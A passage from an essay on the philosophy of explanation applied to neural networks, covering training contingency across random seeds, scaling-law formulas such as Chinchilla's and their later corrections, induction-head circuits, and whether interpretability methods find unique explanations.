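The average can also hide large differences in a particular ability. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers with many seeds on tasks such as counting, then tested them on longer sequences than those in training. At some sizes the results fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. If 20% of seeds reach an accuracy of 90% and the rest only 10%, the average is 26%, an accuracy that none of the models has. Zhao and colleagues argue that an ability can seem to appear suddenly in larger models even though the proportion of successful seeds rises gradually, because an experimenter with one model of each size sees only a failure followed by a success.

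This is strong contingency in training, since only the seeds differ. There can still be a stable generalization about how likely the ability is at a given size, much like Creath's statistical laws, but we could not use it to determine whether a particular network has the ability.

### Differences that come from the tools

Some apparent differences between networks come from the methods researchers use to study them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same language model with the same data, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. In one case, autoencoders that each learned about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B shared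 only about 30% of them across seeds.

The language model was identical each time, so this variation is not evidence about whether language models differ, but researchers can use it as a baseline. If autoencoders trained on two different language models shared 25% of their features, we could not conclude much from the other 75%, because most of those features would fail to match even if the models were identical. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the list of features an autoencoder finds is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but not a complete inventory of the features the network uses. Franklin-Hall used the example of quarter-neurons to raise a similar doubt about how to divide a mechanism into parts.

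A poorly chosen tool can also make two similar networks look different. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one used for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because the researchers had analysed multiplication with waves suited to addition. For a prime modulus, one can write every number except zero as a power of a fixed number. With a modulus of 7, that number can be 3, since 2 is 3² (9 leaves a remainder of 2), 6 is 3³ (27 leaves a remainder of 6), and so on. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents and get 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 5, just as 12 does. If we order the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies stand out and the method turns out to be addition on a circle.

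### Branching a run from a checkpoint

The closest counterpart to reviving frozen bacteria is to save a network partway through training, make two copies, and train each on the same data in a different random order. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues (2020) did this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. To test whether the two solutions were connected, they gradually changed the weights of one copy into those of the other along a straight line. If the error stays low all the way, the solutions lie in the same low region of the loss, but if it rises, a barrier separates them. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has a barrier between its lowest points, w = −1 and w = 1, because it rises to 1 at w = 0.

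When the copies of standard image classifiers separated at the very start of training, they usually ended up with a barrier between them, even though they had the same initial weights. There was no barrier when they separated later, after about 3% of training for a small network on a simple set of pictures and about 20% for a larger one on ImageNet. After that point, the order of the data still affected the final weights but not which region they ended up in.

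Two networks can work the same way and still have a barrier between them. If they differ only in the order of their hidden units, averaging their weights combines units that do different jobs. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one network to match those of another before testing points on the line between them. The barrier disappeared for some very wide image classifiers trained from different seeds. It remained for other networks, and narrower ones were harder to match.

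Gül Sena Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made the test more sensitive in *The Butterfly Effect*. They changed the weights of one copy very slightly and otherwise trained both copies identically. Early in training, even this sent the copies to different solutions, but the effect quickly weakened as training went on. In Lenski's replays, history made a rare outcome more likely, while in these networks it mostly makes outcomes less varied.

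These results concern weights and error on familiar kinds of example. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found much larger differences in behaviour on an unfamiliar kind. They further trained 100 copies of one trained language model, BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the data and in the initial weights of the small part that outputs the answer. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracies were all between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

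This is some of the strongest evidence that contingency in training can matter to users. BERT is old and small, so the gap may be a different size in current models. But the explanation doesn't depend on BERT's age or size. The training examples rarely penalized a network for ignoring word order, so networks could have about the same loss whether or not they ignored it. Barriers also separated the clusters of text classifiers that Saphra's co-authors found.

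### Whether large models converge

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that such differences shrink as networks become more capable. Under their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks with different designs, and even different kinds of training data, converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. For their main evidence, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then measured how often both kinds of model placed the same items closest to each other. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. By chance, two unrelated models would share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 items. Huh and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

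The most influential criticism of such scores comes from Gröger and colleagues (2026), who argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more similar just because they are larger. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 give 2,304. If the scores are partly noise, the best match will tend to be higher when there are more comparisons. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to measure how high the scores would be by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards similarity in larger models then largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but not for measures that compare nearest neighbours.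 Larger models became more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend because of how it treats the best match over layers. They point out that agreement about neighbours is a much weaker kind of agreement than Huh and colleagues hypothesise. Convergence of the whole arrangement is therefore neither established nor refuted.

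Philosophers would also want to know what a shared pattern represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations, which become easier to find as models grow. It recommends studying how a network uses a representation in a task, as well as comparing patterns. Switching off GPT-2's universal neurons was a simple test of this kind.

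### Shared data and shared design

Two networks can also be alike because people built them alike and trained them on the same data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights, using a measure of similarity on which 1 means identical up to rotation and overall scale. Models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Training made the models less alike on this measure, and a high score between two trained models is not by itself evidence that they learned the same thing. These scores don't establish the paper's conclusion that the similarity left after training is a residue of shared design and data, because training could have erased most of the original similarity and created a new one with a lower score. Untrained networks may be alike only because they change their inputs very little.

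*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) provides more specific evidence for the influence of data. In three of the four models tested, words that often occur together formed clear clusters, but synonyms that look different did so in only one. This suggests that the models mostly share the statistics of their training text and, to a lesser extent, its meaning. Four models are too few to settle the question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for similarity overwhelming, but adds that the models alone are unlikely to explain the similarity, because a representation also depends on the inputs researchers choose for the comparison.

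Similarity between networks is easier to explain for modular addition. Arithmetic fixes the data completely, and circles appear in networks of several designs, so the task probably explains most of the similarity. Nobody has separated the causes so well for large language models, which mostly have similar designs and learn from overlapping collections of text. A better test would change one factor at a time, for example by training the same design on collections of text with no common source, using several random seeds for each collection.

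How lawlike a generalization about language models is depends on why it holds, as with generalizations about traits that evolved repeatedly. If any good predictor of the world must represent a concept in the same way, the generalization should extend to model designs and training texts that nobody has tried. If the models represent the concept alike only because they were trained on much the same web pages, models trained on other texts could be exceptions.

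## Scaling laws and circuits as explanations of networks

Language models are a good test case for each account of explanation. Researchers can predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on, using a formula that is about as close as the field comes to a covering law. They have also worked out how a circuit called the induction head continues a repeated sequence, and their description looks much like a mechanism in the sense of Machamer and colleagues.

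### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They summarized the results in the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's loss at the end of training, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means this probability was typically e⁻², or about 13.5%. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training.

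For a worked prediction it is best to use the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later obtained from the same experiments:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Google DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights. Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation, but made it four times smaller and gave it over four times as much text. The formula gives these losses:

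| | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

So the smaller model, Chinchilla, should predict text slightly better than Gopher, and it did better on every part of a large collection of test texts. It also answered 67.6% of questions correctly on exams in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have included more of the test texts.

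### How the constants changed

Companies care about the formula mainly because they can use it to divide a fixed amount of computation between size and data. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a model with twice as many weights can train on only half as many tokens. The best split is where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because there the benefit of a 1% increase in size equals the harm from the matching 1% cut in data. The best N therefore grows as computation to the power a = β/(α + β), and the best D as computation to the power 1 − a.

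Jared Kaplan and colleagues had studied the same trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and reached a very different answer. The table shows what each estimate of a implies for a tenfold increase in computation.

| Estimate | a | Weights multiplied by | Tokens multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, from the best training runs | 0.50 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
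| Hoffmann and colleagues, from the formula | 0.46 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, from the formula | 0.51 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says Kaplan's team got its result because it used early stages of training instead of completed runs, which made large, briefly trained models look better than they were. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song argued in 2024 that much of the difference between the two teams' results comes from how they counted weights. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, which make up a large share of a small model's weights.

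Hoffmann's fit was wrong too. His team's formula implied about 70 tokens per weight, although they trained Chinchilla on 20, as their other two methods recommended. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. They noticed that Hoffmann's team had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent *a*, which is so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish. The program fitting the constants had stopped too early. The published paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

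With both errors corrected, the equation agrees with the other two methods and gives a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per weight. This is good evidence for the equation's form, since the disagreement came from the fitting. But the form has limits even within these experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight because those runs had much higher losses than models trained with similar amounts of computation.

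### What the constants depend on

The constants also change with the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to models trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. The fit assumed that α and β were equal and gave 0.353 for both, and the other constants changed too. Other researchers have found that better text lowers the best number of tokens per weight.

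The best amount of training data for a given amount of computation also depends on the type of model. Diffusion language models fill in many missing tokens over several passes instead of predicting one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that their best size and amount of data also grow at about the same rate, with a ≈ 0.50. But for a given amount of computation, the best diffusion model needs between 2.2 and 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule gives, and is correspondingly smaller.

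*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why that advice can be given as a single number of tokens per weight. Under the formula, the best ratio is proportional to the amount of computation raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). With the corrected constants, this exponent is about −0.025, so a thousandfold increase in computation lowers the ratio by only 16%. With Hoffmann's original constants, the same increase would raise the ratio by 82%. The rule of 20 tokens per weight therefore depends on α and β being nearly equal, which researchers found by measurement.

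Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations of the exponents, although none yet predicts them reliably. One is based on the number of dimensions along which the data vary. On a line, halving the gaps between evenly spaced points takes twice as many points, but in ten dimensions it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many, so errors shrink much more slowly as points are added. Two papers from 2026 suggest that the exponents may also depend on the network's design and on the algorithm that updates the weights. Scaling laws have good measurements but no accepted derivation, whereas for Kleiber's rule biologists had a derivation of the exponent 3/4 that later measurements undermined.

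### Whether the formula is a law

The formula is not a strict law, because its constants hold only for one design of network trained on one body of text. We could claim that every family of networks has some set of constants that makes the formula true. This claim is more general but rules out much less, since a formula with five adjustable constants can fit many smooth curves. Newton's law of gravitation also does not specify the masses, but it fixes the exponent for distance, whereas the exponents in this formula also vary. Beatty could add that both the text and the design are products of human history.

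The formula does well on most of Mitchell's scales. It is simple enough for anyone to use with a calculator, and size and data together determine the average loss closely. It is also fairly stable as models grow. In one set of experiments, Hoffmann's team used at most 3 × 10²¹ operations per model, and Chinchilla took almost 200 times as many. The formula is less accurate for particular abilities, which can differ between random seeds even when the average loss hardly does. How people should use it also depends on their purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, 20 tokens per weight is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Companies often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run.

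The formula also passes Woodward's test, since researchers can choose N and D freely and the relation still holds over a wide range of choices. The runs behind the formula are good evidence for this because they varied size and data systematically. The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher is weaker evidence. It is not a clean intervention, because Hoffmann's team also changed the algorithm that updates the weights, the way text is split into tokens and the mixture of training texts, and they report that the new algorithm lowered the loss by itself.

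Hempel would accept the formula as part of an explanation of why Chinchilla beat Gopher, since the result follows from it and the facts about the two models. Craver could object, as he did to Hodgkin and Huxley's model, that the formula is a curve fitted to data. We can use it to calculate how much lower a larger network's loss will be, but not to learn what the additional weights do.

### How an induction head works

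A transformer processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. At first the list represents only the token at that position, and each layer then adds to those numbers. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier positions to later ones. It calculates two more lists at each position, a query and a key, and copies most from the positions whose keys best match the current position's query.

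Nelson Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Suppose that a text mentions Carl Hempel, and that the word "Carl" appears again a few sentences later. If we treat each word as one token, the circuit works as follows:

1. A head in an early layer, called a previous-token head, copies information from each position to the next. The numbers at the position of "Hempel" now also record that the preceding token was "Carl".
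2. In a later layer, the induction head calculates a query from the second "Carl". It matches the key at the position of "Hempel", because that key records which token came before.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position, "Hempel", to the position of the second "Carl".
4. This raises the score of "Hempel" as the next token.

The circuit doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it also works on random sequences. It fits the definition of Machamer and colleagues well:

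| Part of a mechanism | In the induction circuit |
|---|---|
| Set-up | Trained weights, and a text in which a token from earlier has just appeared again |
| Entities | The two heads and the lists of numbers at each position |
| Activities | Copying, matching and adding |
| Termination | A higher probability for the token that came next the first time |

The description also has productive continuity, because the match in the second step depends on what the first head copied. We can therefore predict that a one-layer transformer will not form this circuit, since its heads all work at the same time and no key yet contains the preceding token. Catherine Olsson and colleagues confirmed this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). When they changed the design to mix each key with the preceding one, one-layer models showed the same sudden improvement in using earlier text as deeper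 models did.

The dispute over whether activities need laws hardly arises at the lowest level of this mechanism. We can ask why like charges repel in a neuron, but a network's simplest activities are addition and multiplication, and their results follow from arithmetic. We need to explain instead why training produced weights that combine these operations in this way.

### What happens when researchers switch heads off

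Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of its prompt. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference grew suddenly, at about the time induction heads formed. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed much of the difference. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

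Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova later switched off a small share of the heads in two larger models, with 8 billion and 20 billion weights. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to the level of guessing.

In-context learning can also mean learning a task from examples in the prompt, and induction heads may matter less for this. Suppose a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", then gives "early". The right answer, "late", appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model cannot find it by copying. Researchers have found other heads, called function vector heads, whose output represents the task. If researchers insert this output into the model while it processes a prompt without examples, the model will often still give opposites.

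In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 language models. Switching off function vector heads reduced accuracy on in-context learning tasks more than switching off induction heads did, especially in larger models. They also found that many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

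This shows that researchers had used the circuit to explain too much, but it does not refute the account of how induction heads continue a repeated sequence. Olsson's team measured loss on ordinary text, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks with examples, and the two phenomena can have different mechanisms even though they share a name. Mechanists already hold that what belongs to a mechanism depends on the phenomenon it explains.

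### What philosophers make of interpretability

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, make testable predictions and are causal-mechanistic. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they say that a causal-mechanistic explanation gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect, instead of correlations or general laws. The induction circuit meets this definition, unlike the scaling formula.

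The companion paper, however, counts lawfulness as a virtue of explanations and criticizes interpretability researchers for neglecting it. If two explanations describe a chain of causes, the one that also draws on general principles about networks is better in this respect. Leuridan wanted something similar from models of mechanisms, but he thought they required laws.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also believe that the field seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense, and credit Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook with arguing this in 2024. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), Kästner and Crook contrast this approach with "divide-and-conquer" methods, which explain a system only in particular contexts. One such method scores how much each word of a prompt contributed to a single answer.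 Kästner and Crook want researchers to combine many experiments into an account of the whole system, as biologists do.

The induction circuit falls short of that aim. It explains one behaviour well, but a large model has thousands of attention heads, and an account of the whole model would have to explain how they work together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field depends on what they call the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize. Anyone who shares Rosenberg's worry about complexity will doubt this conjecture.

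### Whether features are real parts

The two heads of an induction circuit are easy to identify because engineers built the network out of heads, but researchers have to discover its features, which is harder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could detect them. A critic could reply that many different lists of features describe the same network, so there may be no fact about which features it has.

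Williams and colleagues first distinguish two meanings of "feature". It can mean the vehicle, which is something inside the network, such as a pattern of activity, or the content, which is what that pattern represents, such as a curve in a picture. Only the vehicle can be an entity in a mechanism, because the content is not inside the network. Researchers therefore have to establish both that the pattern plays a causal role and what it represents.

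Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. When researchers let a sparse autoencoder find more features, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. Many researchers see this as a sign that they have not yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues answer that mechanisms are nested inside one another, so a biologist can study an organ or its cells without either being the true level. They think we should judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

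This is a good answer to the problem of splitting if the narrow features really are finer divisions of the broad one. It is less convincing for Paulo and Belrose's mismatched lists, which came from autoencoders of the same size and so are not at different levels. Both lists could still be useful, but then a feature's presence on one of them is weak evidence that it is part of the mechanism.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

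The same doubt applies to whole circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the standard interpretability tests lead to a single explanation of a network's behaviour. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1.

Researchers first looked for circuits in a network by removing parts of it and checking whether the rest still gave the right answers. They found 85 circuits that gave only right answers. They then tried to interpret each circuit by treating every unit as a simple logical operation, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of over 45,000.

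A single unit can have several interpretations because its output is a number, and researchers have to decide which numbers count as "on". Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, so its output is 0 if both are off, 1 if one is on and 2 if both are on. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", the unit computes OR, but if we count only 2, it computes AND. The rest of the network sometimes rules out one of these interpretations. If the only other unit computes AND, this one can't be interpreted as AND too, because both units would then be "off" whether no input or one input was on, and the network has to distinguish these cases. In larger networks, many interpretations remain possible.

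Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could implement it. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the same network. Both algorithms passed a demanding test, which changes the network's internal state and checks that the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

The problem got worse with size. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. The problem shrank when they trained a network on up to four tasks at once, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

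These counts probably overstate the disagreement. A circuit that works will often still work with an extra connection that does nothing, and few people would call the larger circuit a rival explanation. The first test is also weaker than Craver's test for parts, because it shows that a circuit could do the job by itself but not that the network relies on it when everything else is present. However, neither point accounts for the result of the second search, where researchers intervened on the network and two different algorithms still passed.

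Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is to accept many explanations as long as each helps people predict and control the network. Another is to require an explanation to account for everything in the network, including why the parts it omits don't matter. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who claims this should explain why the problem would disappear.

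Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a unique explanation to find. They call an explanation faithful if it matches the network's activity at every layer, not just its output. This excludes many accounts that happen to give the right answers. But an account in terms of AND and OR contains only zeros and ones, so someone first has to decide which levels of activity count as zero and which as one, and the many interpretations came from that choice. In a companion paper, they add that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that any small change would make it more complicated or a worse fit to the data, but two quite different algorithms could both pass that test.

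*Evaluating Explanations* gives a published example of this problem, in which two accounts of networks trained on permutations, one by Chughtai's team and one by Stander's, both seemed valid but contradict each other. The explanation of the induction circuit is better supported because it also predicts things it was not meant to explain, such as what happens in a one-layer transformer. But those predictions support the general description of the mechanism more than any claim about exactly which attention heads take part in it in a large model.

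### How the two approaches fit together

Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science", which depends more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. They think this is natural because nobody can write down an equation that distinguishes dogs from cats in a photograph, so an account of how a network does so has to use concepts people recognize. A mathematical theory of training would be quantitative, but too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

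They therefore expect the two approaches to help each other. Theory could make the assumptions of interpretability precise, for example that features are directions in a network's activity or that a circuit occupies only a few components. It could also explain why training produces particular circuits. Interpretability also gives theorists phenomena to explain. For example, several mathematical studies have already followed the discovery of induction heads and examined how these form.

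The action potential shows that such a combination can work, since Hodgkin and Huxley's equations and the later discovery of ion channels explain different parts of it. Researchers have not yet joined scaling laws and circuits in this way for networks. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues try to connect them by supposing that a model's performance depends on many separate skills, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. Each skill could be a circuit such as the induction head. A single skill may then appear suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly.

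If the nth most useful skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/n^(1+α), then a model that has learned the first n skills has a loss from the remaining ones roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its size, this gives the term A/N^α in Hoffmann's formula. Data also limit the number of skills, because a rare skill has to appear often enough for a model to learn it. The nth skill comes up about D/n^(1+α) times in D tokens, so the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and β should equal α/(1 + α).

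This explanation can be tested because it predicts one exponent from the other. If α is 0.348, β should be about 0.26. Hoffmann's published value of 0.28 was close, but Besiroglu and colleagues obtained 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. Their correction made the formula consistent with Chinchilla, but it counts against this explanation of the formula, at least in its simplest form.
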